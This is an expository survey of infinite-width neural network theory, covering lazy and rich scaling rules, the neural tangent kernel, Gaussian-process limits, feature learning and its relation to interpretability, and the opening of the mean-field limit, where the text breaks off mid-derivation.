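# What infinite-width limits of neural networks say about learned representations

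## Width, scaling rules and what counts as a learned representation

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the *width* of a hidden layer is the number of neurons in it. An *infinite-width limit* is the theoretical network that results as the width grows without bound.

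Although nobody trains infinitely wide networks, theorists study them for the same reason that physicists derive the ideal gas law from infinitely many particles. The random variations of individual particles average out, and a few overall quantities obey a simple equation that still describes a finite amount of real gas. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Discretization Hypothesis for the belief behind this work, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. The hypothesis is unproven, and a general benefit of finite size that no other method could provide would refute it.

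A network's infinite-width limit depends on its *parametrization*, the rule for how the initial weights, the learning rate and any fixed multipliers change with width. Under one common parametrization, training changes the hidden layers less as width grows, and not at all in the limit, although the output still learns. Under another, training changes both the hidden layers and the output even in the limit. A short calculation on a small network shows why.

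### A two-layer network in symbols

Let the input $x$ be a list of $D$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, scaled so that $x$ has length one as a vector. Hidden neuron $i$ has its own list of $D$ weights, $w_i$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the neuron's *preactivation*, $h_i = w_i \cdot x$. A fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ turns this into the neuron's *activation*, $\varphi(h_i)$. (A common choice of $\varphi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) With $N$ hidden neurons the output is

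$$f(x) = s_N \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\varphi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $a_i$ is the output weight of neuron $i$ and $s_N$ is a multiplier that depends only on the width. The network has two layers of weights, the $w_i$ and the $a_i$, and a single hidden layer. The vector of all $N$ activations is the network's *representation* of $x$.

In larger architectures, several quantities play the role of $N$. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) lists the number of channels in a convolutional network, the size of a transformer's residual stream (the vector each token position carries from layer to layer) and the dimension of the keys and queries in an attention head.

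Before training, every weight is set to a random value, called its *initialization*. Here each entry of $w_i$ and each $a_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The preactivations then have a typical size of one at any width. Theorists call such a quantity "of order one", meaning that it neither grows nor shrinks with $N$, regardless of constant factors like 2 or 0.3.

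Training uses *gradient descent*. For an example $x$ with target $y$, the error is $e = y - f(x)$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times that rate from the weight, where $\eta$ is a chosen number called the learning rate.

The last definition is the *feature kernel*, which compares the representations of two inputs:

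$$\Phi(x, x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varphi(w_i \cdot x)\,\varphi(w_i \cdot x').$$

An entry in this table is large when the two inputs excite the same neurons and small when they excite different ones. For 50 inputs the table is 50 by 50 at any width, so it can converge to a limit even as the representation vectors get longer. *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023) proves that it does so at initialization, where the kernel of an infinitely wide layer no longer depends on the random draw. However, the kernel records geometry only up to rotation. Rotating all the representation vectors together in their $N$-dimensional space leaves every entry the same, although it may change the activation of every neuron.

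### One step of gradient descent under two scaling rules

At initialization the sum over neurons has $N$ terms of random sign. They mostly cancel, which leaves a total of about $\sqrt{N}$ and not $N$. Choosing $s_N = N^{-1/2}$ therefore gives an initial output of order one, and this looks like the natural choice. Keep the learning rate at order one as well. Differentiating the loss gives the change in each weight after one step, and since $x$ has length one, the changes in preactivation and output weight are

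$$\delta h_i = \frac{\eta e}{\sqrt{N}}\, a_i\,\varphi'(h_i), \qquad \delta a_i = \frac{\eta e}{\sqrt{N}}\, \varphi(h_i).$$

Both shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. The output does not. Adding up the effect of all these small changes gives, to first order,

$$\delta f \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a_i\varphi'(h_i)\,\delta h_i + \varphi(h_i)\,\delta a_i\big] = \eta e \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[a_i^2\varphi'(h_i)^2 + \varphi(h_i)^2\big].$$

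Every term in the last sum is a square, so nothing cancels. The random initial weights make contributions to the output with mixed signs, while gradient descent shifts every neuron in the direction that reduces the error. If a million neurons each shift the sum by a thousandth in the same direction, and the output multiplier is a thousandth, the output changes by an amount of order one.

Now take $s_N = N^{-1}$ and multiply the learning rate by $N$. The gradient at each neuron is smaller by a further factor of $\sqrt{N}$, but the larger learning rate more than compensates:

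$$\delta h_i = \eta e\, a_i\,\varphi'(h_i), \qquad \delta a_i = \eta e\,\varphi(h_i).$$

No power of $N$ is left. The first-order change in the output comes out exactly as before, $\eta e$ times an average of squares, and so it is again of order one. (It is no longer the whole change. The neurons have now moved by a finite amount, and products of their movements do not fade with width.)

In numbers, with all constants set to one:

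| Width $N$ | Preactivation shift, $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule | Preactivation shift, $1/N$ rule | Output shift, either rule | Initial output, $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule | Initial output, $1/N$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

With the $1/\sqrt{N}$ multiplier, a learning rate high enough to move the neurons makes training diverge. A rate of order $\sqrt{N}$ would shift each preactivation by order one, but the output would then jump by order $\sqrt{N}$. Taking more steps does not help either if their number stays fixed as the network widens, because a fixed number of shifts of size $N^{-1/2}$ still adds up to a shift of order $N^{-1/2}$. A smaller output multiplier allows the neurons to move, and it also makes the initial output close to zero.

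Training under the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule is *lazy* when the network is wide: the representations barely move and the network behaves as a linear function of its parameters. Training under the $1/N$ rule is *rich*, and theorists describe it by following the whole population of neurons. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places the two at the ends of one scale. The paper analyzes a three-layer linear network under three requirements: the output must change at a rate that does not depend on width, each layer's change in representation must help lower the loss, and no layer's weight update may be negligible. If the initial activations are also fixed at order one, the only remaining choice is how far the hidden representation moves in one step. This distance can scale as $N^r$, with $r$ anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Since the representation vector has a length of about $\sqrt{N}$,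 its relative change vanishes in the infinite-width limit for every $r$ below 1/2. An infinitely wide network is therefore either lazy or fully rich, while a finite one can also be anywhere in between.

This is a scaling argument about behaviour near initialization, and Karkada says explicitly that it gives no conclusion about convergence or the quality of the solution. The predicted exponents matched measurements on three-layer linear networks. In a convolutional network learning CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, training with $r$ outside the permitted range either diverged or converged very slowly, and the effect grew with width. The default settings of most deep learning software, the *standard parametrization*, do not fall on the scale, and the calculation predicts that training under them diverges once the network is wide enough. However, Karkada had to raise the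 learning rate from 0.1 to 1 to see this divergence at practical widths, so an ordinary network of moderate width can still train stably.

Pehlevan and Bordelon reach the same division for networks of any fixed depth. They start from the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule, divide the output by a further $N^d$, and require that preactivations start at order one and that both predictions and hidden preactivations change by order one during training. Only $d = 1/2$ satisfies all three conditions, and any smaller $d$ gives the lazy limit. Their derivation holds the number of training examples fixed while the width goes to infinity. People train large models in nearly the opposite regime, with far more examples than neurons in a layer.

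The rule describes how a network changes as it widens, but it does not determine whether a given finite network is lazy or rich, because that also depends on constants that the calculation drops. Atanasov and colleagues add an extra output multiplier $\alpha$ to the $1/\sqrt{N}$ network. If the learning rate scales as $\alpha^{-2}$, each preactivation moves by about $1/(\alpha\sqrt{N})$ per step. At $N = 100$, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 therefore increases the shifts from about 0.1 to about 1 without changing the width. Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration of this effect by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier, the 200 weight vectors grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the loss also fell, but the weight vectors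 hardly moved.

### Four levels of prediction

A theory of representations should predict more than whether they move. An infinite-width limit can make predictions at four levels, and a network that learns to read handwritten digits gives an example of each.

- The function learned: which digit the network reports for an image it has never seen, and how often it is wrong.
- The geometry of the representations: whether two images of a 0 end up with similar representations, and a 0 and a 1 with dissimilar ones. The feature kernel holds this information.
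- The distribution of neurons: what share of neurons respond to 0s only, to 0s and 1s, or to everything.
- The mechanism: by what steps the network gets from pixels to answer, for instance whether some neurons detect a closed loop and pass that on to the output for 0.

A theory can correctly predict the function a network computes without predicting the geometry of its hidden representations. The clearest examples are linear networks, where $\varphi$ is the identity and the output is $W_2 W_1 x$ for two weight matrices. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch and shear the hidden representation almost arbitrarily. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the complete set of optimal solutions for such networks and illustrates them with one that solves the task perfectly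 while its hidden representations of the training items form the outline of an elephant. The geometry is predictable, up to rotation and reflection, only for special solutions such as those with the smallest total squared weights. Robustness to noise in the weights singles these out, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. So a theory that predicts the function must also explain which solution training finds before it can predict the geometry.

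van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, supply an example that bears directly on the lazy and rich regimes. They studied wide networks with $1/N$ output scaling, drawing weights from a Bayesian posterior (a probability distribution over weights given the data) and not from gradient descent. In the linear case the last hidden layer acquires strong, task-dependent structure, and yet the average prediction is identical to that of a lazy network, whose hidden layer learns almost nothing. The two differ in how much individual predictions scatter around the average, which does affect the error rate. Someone looking only at average outputs could not tell whether the network had learned a representation.

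The same work shows that the geometry of a layer's representation does not determine what its individual neurons do. Suppose a layer has four neurons and must separate two classes. In one code, class A gives activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and class B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). In another, A gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and B gives (0, 0, 1, 1). The feature kernels differ only by a factor of two, because each class's overlap with itself doubles in the second code and the overlap between classes is zero in both. But the first code uses one neuron per class and leaves half the layer inactive, while the second spreads each class over half the layer. A theory written entirely in terms of kernels averages this difference away. van Meegen and Sompolinsky found that the kind of code a network learns depends on $\varphi$. On a random two-class task, 500-neuron networks had similar kernels, but every neuron responded in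 graded fashion when $\varphi$ was linear, large groups of neurons shared the same response when it was S-shaped, and only a few neurons were active when it was the ReLU.

Knowing how each neuron responds is not enough to identify the mechanism, at least in deep networks. If 50 neurons in a layer respond identically, a neuron in the next layer can get its input from any of them, and a table of response types will not show which. In a two-layer network, the joint distribution of $w_i$ and $a_i$ determines the output completely and so contains the mechanism, but a formula for that distribution does not yet explain how the network solves its task.

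### Two senses of "feature"

In deep learning theory, *feature learning* means a change in hidden representations during training that does not vanish as width grows. The $1/N$ rule permits this change, unlike the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule. Simon and colleagues note that the definition is much debated, but that everyone agrees the hidden activations on a given input must at least change from their initial values. Feature learning in this sense does not require the new representation to be useful or to make sense to a person.

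Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to explain trained networks by their internal workings, use "feature" in a different sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. In practice, researchers use the word more loosely, for individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) records. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out a deeper ambiguity, since "feature" can mean either the part of the model that does the representing (a neuron, a direction) or the property of the input that it represents (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment). An *interpretable feature*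 is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. As *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes, the theorists' definition is precise but offers little interpretability, while the interpretability researchers' definitions generally lack a precise mathematical form.

A network can learn features that do not help it on new data. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on correctly labelled data and on the same data with shuffled labels, which left only noise to learn. A measure based on the last layer's feature kernel was much the same in both cases, for CIFAR-10 and for a family of synthetic functions. A measure based on changes in the network's gradients also failed to distinguish true from shuffled labels on CIFAR-10. It did distinguish them on the synthetic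 functions, given about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the output removed the difference and left the error on new data largely unchanged. These measures track how much a representation changes and are a poor guide to whether the change helps. Conversely, a lazy network can perform well without learning features if its random initial representation happens to suit the task.

What interpretability researchers need from a theory depends on what they are looking for. If they are looking for features as directions, the feature kernel, which consists of the inner products between the representations of different inputs, provides much of the necessary information. The kernel alone determines whether some weighted sum of activations can read off a property across a set of inputs. It is not enough for the causal half of Barez and colleagues' definition, because the effect of pushing activations along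 a direction depends on what later layers do with them. The kernel also does not by itself identify which directions the network uses as its units. Identifying them is harder when there is *superposition*, the overlapping of more interpretable features than the layer has dimensions.

Researchers who study individual neurons need the distribution of neurons, not just the feature kernel. For some years this case seemed less important. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations using a large set of learned directions, few of them active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do,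 and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Rotating the hidden layer would destroy this sparsity without changing the feature kernel.

Circuits, the connected groups of components that carry out a computation, belong to the level of mechanism. A theory of circuits would have to predict which components connect and what each contributes, and experimenters would have to be able to test those predictions by altering one component and observing the output. Simon and colleagues list formally defining features, circuits and mechanisms among the open problems of deep learning theory, along with how any such definition would relate to the lazy and rich regimes.

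## Kernel regression with a frozen network: the neural tangent kernel limit

Under the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule, a wide network can fit its training data while each neuron's weights move by only about $N^{-1/2}$. A smooth function stays close to its tangent over such short distances, so the output is nearly linear in the weights throughout training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used this to solve the training dynamics of infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth. A two-layer network is enough to show the steps.

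### From a Taylor expansion to a fixed kernel

Collect all the weights into one vector $\theta$, with initial value $\theta_0$. The first-order Taylor expansion of the output around $\theta_0$ is

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, although it can be a complicated function of $x$. It amounts to ordinary linear regression with the gradient in place of the raw input.

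Now take $n$ training examples, the loss $\tfrac12\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)^2$, and gradient descent in steps so small that time $t$ is effectively continuous. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it is in the training set, changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x,x_j)\,\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

$K$ is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how much correcting the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. This equation holds at any width if we compute $K$ from the current weights, but then $K$ changes during training and the equation is hard to solve.

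For the two-layer network, with $h_i = w_i\cdot x$ and $h_i' = w_i \cdot x'$, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi(h_i)\varphi(h_i') + (x\cdot x')\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i^2\,\varphi'(h_i)\varphi'(h_i').$$

The first term comes from training the output weights and is the feature kernel $\Phi$. The second comes from training the hidden weights. At initialization both are averages over $N$ independent random neurons, so they converge to fixed values, with random deviations of about $N^{-1/2}$. For the ReLU and two inputs of length one at an angle $\gamma$, the limit is

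$$K(\gamma) = \frac{\sin\gamma + 2(\pi-\gamma)\cos\gamma}{2\pi},$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.80 at 30 degrees and 0.16 at a right angle.

The kernel also stays fixed during training. If every $h_i$ and $a_i$ shifts by about $N^{-1/2}$, each term in the two averages shifts by about as much, so the averages shift by at most about $N^{-1/2}$. Longer training does not change this, because the errors and the updates both shrink exponentially.

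Jacot and colleagues proved both facts for deep networks by sending the layers to infinite width one at a time. In their experiments with four-layer networks, 200 steps of training visibly inflated the kernel at width 500 and hardly changed it at width 10,000. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version for finite ReLU networks trained to convergence. The required width is polynomial in the number of training examples and other quantities, so the guarantee applies only to networks much wider than anyone trains. The approximation often works at much smaller widths. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found close agreement between networks of practical size and their linearized versions.

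### Which part of the target the network learns first

With $K$ constant, the training equation is linear. The kernel's values between training examples form an $n \times n$ matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training set that the matrix only rescales, by the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The initial error is a weighted sum of these patterns, and each term decays independently, as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$.

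Suppose there are two training inputs, 30 degrees apart, with targets 1 and 0, and the output starts at 0 on both. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. One eigenvector is $(1,1)$, which raises both outputs together, with eigenvalue 1.8. The other is $(1,-1)$, which separates them, with eigenvalue 0.2. The target splits into $(0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, -0.5)$, so

$$f(x_1) = \tfrac12(1-e^{-1.8t}) + \tfrac12(1-e^{-0.2t}), \qquad f(x_2) = \tfrac12(1-e^{-1.8t}) - \tfrac12(1-e^{-0.2t}).$$

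| Time $t$ | Shared part learned | Difference learned | Output at $x_1$ (target 1) | Output at $x_2$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 97% | 33% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 100% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The network first learns the average of the two targets and then, nine times more slowly, the difference between them. The output at $x_2$ starts at the correct value, rises to about a third and comes back down. Jacot and colleagues see these unequal learning speeds as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned slowly, which have small eigenvalues, are often noisier.

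Once training has converged, the prediction for a new input is

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs and $y$ for their targets (the formula assumes an initial output of zero). Statisticians call this kernel regression. For an input midway between $x_1$ and $x_2$ it gives 0.51.

On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across images, so a network learns the overall level of its target about 42 times faster than the second pattern. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only by the second pattern. The outputs of wider networks followed the predicted straight path more closely. The narrower networks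 converged faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

### The Gaussian process of an untrained network

Before training, the network's output is $N^{-1/2}$ times a sum of $N$ independent terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows. In this limit, its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\Phi(x,x')$, which makes the output a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1996, and in 2018 Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues extended it to deep networks.

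If we treat this random function as a Bayesian prior and condition it on the training data, the average prediction is the kernel regression formula with $\Phi$ in place of $K$. Gradient descent on the output weights alone, with the random hidden layer frozen, gives the same average prediction. The NTK adds the contribution of the hidden weights, which affects training speed. In the two-input example, the ratio between the eigenvalues is 9 for $K$ and about 16 for $\Phi$, so a network that trains only its last layer is slower to distinguish similar inputs. Across random initializations, a lazily trained network's predictions are Gaussian, but they center on the regression with $K$ and their scatter is what remains of the initial random function, so the network is not a draw from the Bayesian posterior.

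Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* describes the Gaussian process as the limit of the first forward pass through the network and the NTK as the limit of the first backward pass. Neither limit describes the network far from its initial weights. Similarly, Aitchison (2019) argues in *Why bigger is not always better* that in infinite Bayesian networks under the usual scaling, the architecture and its settings fix the kernel in advance, so the data cannot change the representation.

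### No learned representation, and nothing to transfer

The feature kernel $\Phi$ is one of the two averages in the NTK, so the argument that $K$ stays fixed during training also applies to $\Phi$. Two images with similar representations in the random network therefore have equally similar ones after training, whatever their labels. The hidden weights still contribute to learning, and with the ReLU they account for half of $K(x,x)$, but training them does not change how similar the layer's representations are to one another.

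The limit therefore predicts the learned function in full, but it predicts that the geometry is that of a random network and that the distribution of neurons stays at its initial Gaussian. The formula for $f(x)$ is a weighted sum over the training examples, with weights that depend on a fixed measure of similarity to $x$. Interpretability researchers would find no structure in the hidden layer that training had added.

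In this limit, pretraining a network on a large dataset does not help with a second task if the output weights are replaced with fresh ones. If only the new output weights are trained, the result depends only on $\Phi$, which pretraining leaves unchanged, so a random network would do equally well. If all the weights are fine-tuned, the predictions are still the same as for a random network, because $K$ and the training data are the same. Keeping the old output weights carries over only the old function, as a starting point.

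Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a fatal weakness of the NTK as a model of practical networks, because so much of deep learning relies on pretraining and even word embeddings stay essentially random in this limit. They also proved that, within a broad family of scaling rules, every stable rule that lets the output learn at all gives either a lazy limit or a rich one.

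In limits that do learn features, pretraining changes the feature kernel, which can help or hurt transfer. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyzes a two-layer linear network in which very rich pretraining reduces the kernel to a single direction, the one the first task needed. Fine-tuning on a second task then suffers because the representation has lost the other directions.

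### Exact kernels against trained networks on CIFAR-10

The prediction formula needs only $K$, so one can compute the output of an infinitely wide network exactly and compare it with a finite network's output. Arora and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for this exact computation with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They tested two designs, one of which used global average pooling, which averages over all image positions before the output layer. The finite networks had 1,024 channels per layer and trained without data augmentation or batch normalization. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, was as follows:

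| Depth | Finite, no pooling | Infinite, no pooling | Finite, pooling | Infinite, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, ten percentage points above earlier fixed kernels and five or six below comparable finite networks. Without pooling, adding layers greatly improved the finite networks but did not improve the kernels. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits, and that theories confined to the NTK regime probably cannot explain all of deep learning's success.

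Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a much broader comparison, again mostly on CIFAR-10. With a small learning rate and no regularization, fully connected networks reached 46–48% accuracy against 58% for their kernels, and convolutional networks without pooling reached 57–61% against 67%. Finite networks outperformed their kernels only when the convolutional networks used pooling, with 80–81% against 77–78%. Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks raised their accuracy to 58%, so their deficit came from the randomness of individual initializations.

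Some of the finite networks' advantage depended on training practices that take them out of the kernel regime. For the convolutional network without pooling, combining weight decay (a penalty on large weights) with early stopping raised accuracy from about 61% to about 76%, well past the kernel. The kernels also improved with a form of whitening, a preprocessing step that reduces the correlations between pixels. It raised the pooled kernels' accuracy to 83%, within two points of finite networks given the same treatment. Another kernel, by Shankar and colleagues, reached 89.8%, though it corresponds to no finite network and they had tuned it on the test set. The Gaussian-process kernel usually did as well as the NTK or better, so the NTK's additional term for the hidden weights usually did not improve accuracy.

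Accuracy on one dataset is a poor test of whether a network has learned representations, because a method whose hidden layers are random and frozen can classify more than 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### How the error falls with more data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argued that the rate at which error falls with more data is a better test than the error at one dataset size, since the ranking can change with size. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10, using the NTK parametrization so that the network would converge to its kernel at infinite width. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network at initialization.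 Halving the error therefore takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite-width kernel. Networks with a quarter of the original width and with 16 times the width had exponents of about 0.28, so even the wide one was far from the kernel limit.

In this parametrization, the network approaches its kernel as it widens, so its performance must at some point get worse. Vyas and colleagues observed this with 4,000 training examples, and more clearly on a second image task with widths up to 4,096. Atanasov and colleagues show a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where test loss rose with width under the NTK parametrization and fell under the maximal-update parametrization. The gap that Arora and colleagues found should therefore be attributed to the $1/\sqrt{N}$ scaling rule, not to infinite width itself.

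Vyas and colleagues also extracted the kernel from networks after training. Regression with that kernel, on the same examples, performed about as well as the network itself. So kernel regression can describe what a trained network does, if the kernel is the one that training produced. That kernel kept improving as the network saw more data, up to about a million examples, and no theory with a fixed kernel can say how. During training the initial kernel was a good description for only about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. After that the network and the initial kernel diverged, and the network's kernel improved steadily. (Fine-tuning a pretrained language model may be closer to linear, as Simon and colleagues note, but the relevant kernel there is also a product of training.)

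*Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) disputes that missing feature learning is the main reason NTK models perform worse than ordinary networks. An infinitely wide random layer already contains every neuron that training could have produced, so the output weights can in principle select the useful ones. Sernau proves that any change to the hidden neurons has an equivalent change to the output weights, and attributes the performance gap partly to the optimizer. The standard NTK corresponds to plain gradient descent, whereas practitioners use adaptive methods such as Adam. In a six-layer transformer language model, replacing the feed-forward blocks with standard NTK versions gave a higher loss than using ordinary blocks with a frozen first layer. Neither version learns features in those blocks, so missing feature learning can't explain the difference. Using an NTK based on Adam-like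 updates eliminated it.

The experiment does show that the optimizer accounts for part of the gap, but the improved kernel matched only the frozen blocks. Sernau left open whether it would match fully trained blocks at greater width. The theorem also covers only what the output weights can express, not how many examples are needed to find the right weights.

### Why a fixed kernel needs about $d^k$ examples

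Suppose each input consists of $d$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of $k$ of them. With $d = 100$ and $k = 3$, the target might be the product of inputs 7, 31 and 88. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ such products, or roughly $d^k/k!$, and any two are uncorrelated over random inputs.

After training on $n$ examples, the prediction of a kernel method is a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot,x_1),\dots,K(\cdot,x_n)$. The labels affect only the weights. The training inputs alone therefore confine the prediction to an $n$-dimensional space of functions, and such a space has little room for a large number of mutually uncorrelated ones. Let $p_S$ be the fraction of the variance of product $S$ that lies inside the space. Then

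$$\sum_S p_S \le n.$$

The kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian weights treats all input coordinates alike, so $p_S$ has the same average for every product. That average is at most $n/\binom{d}{k}$, so the expected squared error is at least $1 - n/\binom{d}{k}$.

For $k=3$ and $d=100$ there are 161,700 products, and explaining half the variance takes at least 81,000 examples. For $k=4$ it takes about two million. Specifying which three inputs matter takes only about 17 bits, so an exhaustive search over triples could find the answer from a few dozen examples. The kernel method cannot narrow its search in this way because its similarity measure gives equal weight to the 97 irrelevant inputs, and more data does not change that. The bound also applies to the infinite random layer in Sernau's argument, even though that layer contains neurons that respond only to inputs 7, 31 and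 88. Similar symmetry arguments limit kernels on modular addition.

The bound does not prove that a network in the rich regime would do better on this target, and pure products are hard for gradient descent in general. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernels when the target depends on a few directions of Gaussian inputs, because the networks learn those directions.

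The bound doesn't apply to a kernel whose architecture already encodes which inputs belong together. Convolution builds in the assumption that nearby pixels matter jointly, and pooling adds the assumption that position matters little. This is probably why the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Lee and colleagues' infinite networks rose from 58% when fully connected to 67% with convolution and 77% with both convolution and pooling.

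### Learning curves, spectral bias and double descent

The same accounting gives a quantitative theory of how error falls with data. Take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs, not just the training set. To a good approximation, and with noiseless data and no regularization, kernel regression on $n$ examples recovers a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

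of each eigenfunction's contribution to the target, where the constant $\kappa$ takes whatever value makes the fractions add up to $n$. Each example thus buys one unit of learning, which goes mostly to the functions with the largest eigenvalues. From the eigenvalues and the target one can compute the expected test error in advance, and Simon and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which such predictions match experiments.

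The eigenvalues also account for *spectral bias*, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) traces this tendency in the NTK regime to the linearized dynamics. The smooth functions, which are relatively few, have large eigenvalues. In the example with random signs, the eigenvalues of all the functions sum to at most $K(x,x) = 1$. The 161,700 products of three inputs share their part of this total equally, so each has an eigenvalue below 0.00001 and is learned correspondingly slowly.

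Linearized networks also show *double descent*, in which test error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of training examples and falls again beyond it. When the two numbers are equal, a linear model generally has only one setting of its weights that fits the data exactly, and fitting the noise along with the signal can require very large weights. With more parameters, many settings fit the data, and gradient descent finds the one closest to its starting point, so the weights need not change as much and the error falls. Because double descent occurs even when the representation is frozen, seeing it in a real network is not evidence that the network has learned a representation.

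## A two-layer network as a population of neurons: the mean-field limit

Under the $1/N$ rule, the distance each neuron moves does not shrink to zero as the network gets wider, so a linear approximation around the initial weights no longer describes training. But the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how many neurons of each kind there are. For a very wide network, one can therefore track a single distribution of neuron parameters instead of $N$ separate neurons, much as a physicist describes a gas by its density. Four groups worked out this *mean-field limit* for two-layer networks in April and May 2018.

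### The force on one neuron

Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the parameters $\theta = (a, w)$ across the hidden layer. The output is

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x) = \int a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\rho(da,dw).$$

For a finite network $\rho$ consists of $N$ equal point masses, and in the limit it becomes a smooth density. Take the loss to be $\tfrac12(y-f(x))^2$ averaged over the data, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for that average. The gradient for any one neuron carries a factor $1/N$, which the learning rate of order $N$ cancels. With small steps, the neuron moves at the rate

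$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,a\,\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,x\big], \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\big].$$

Both expressions are slopes of one function, the correlation between the network's current error and the neuron's own contribution:

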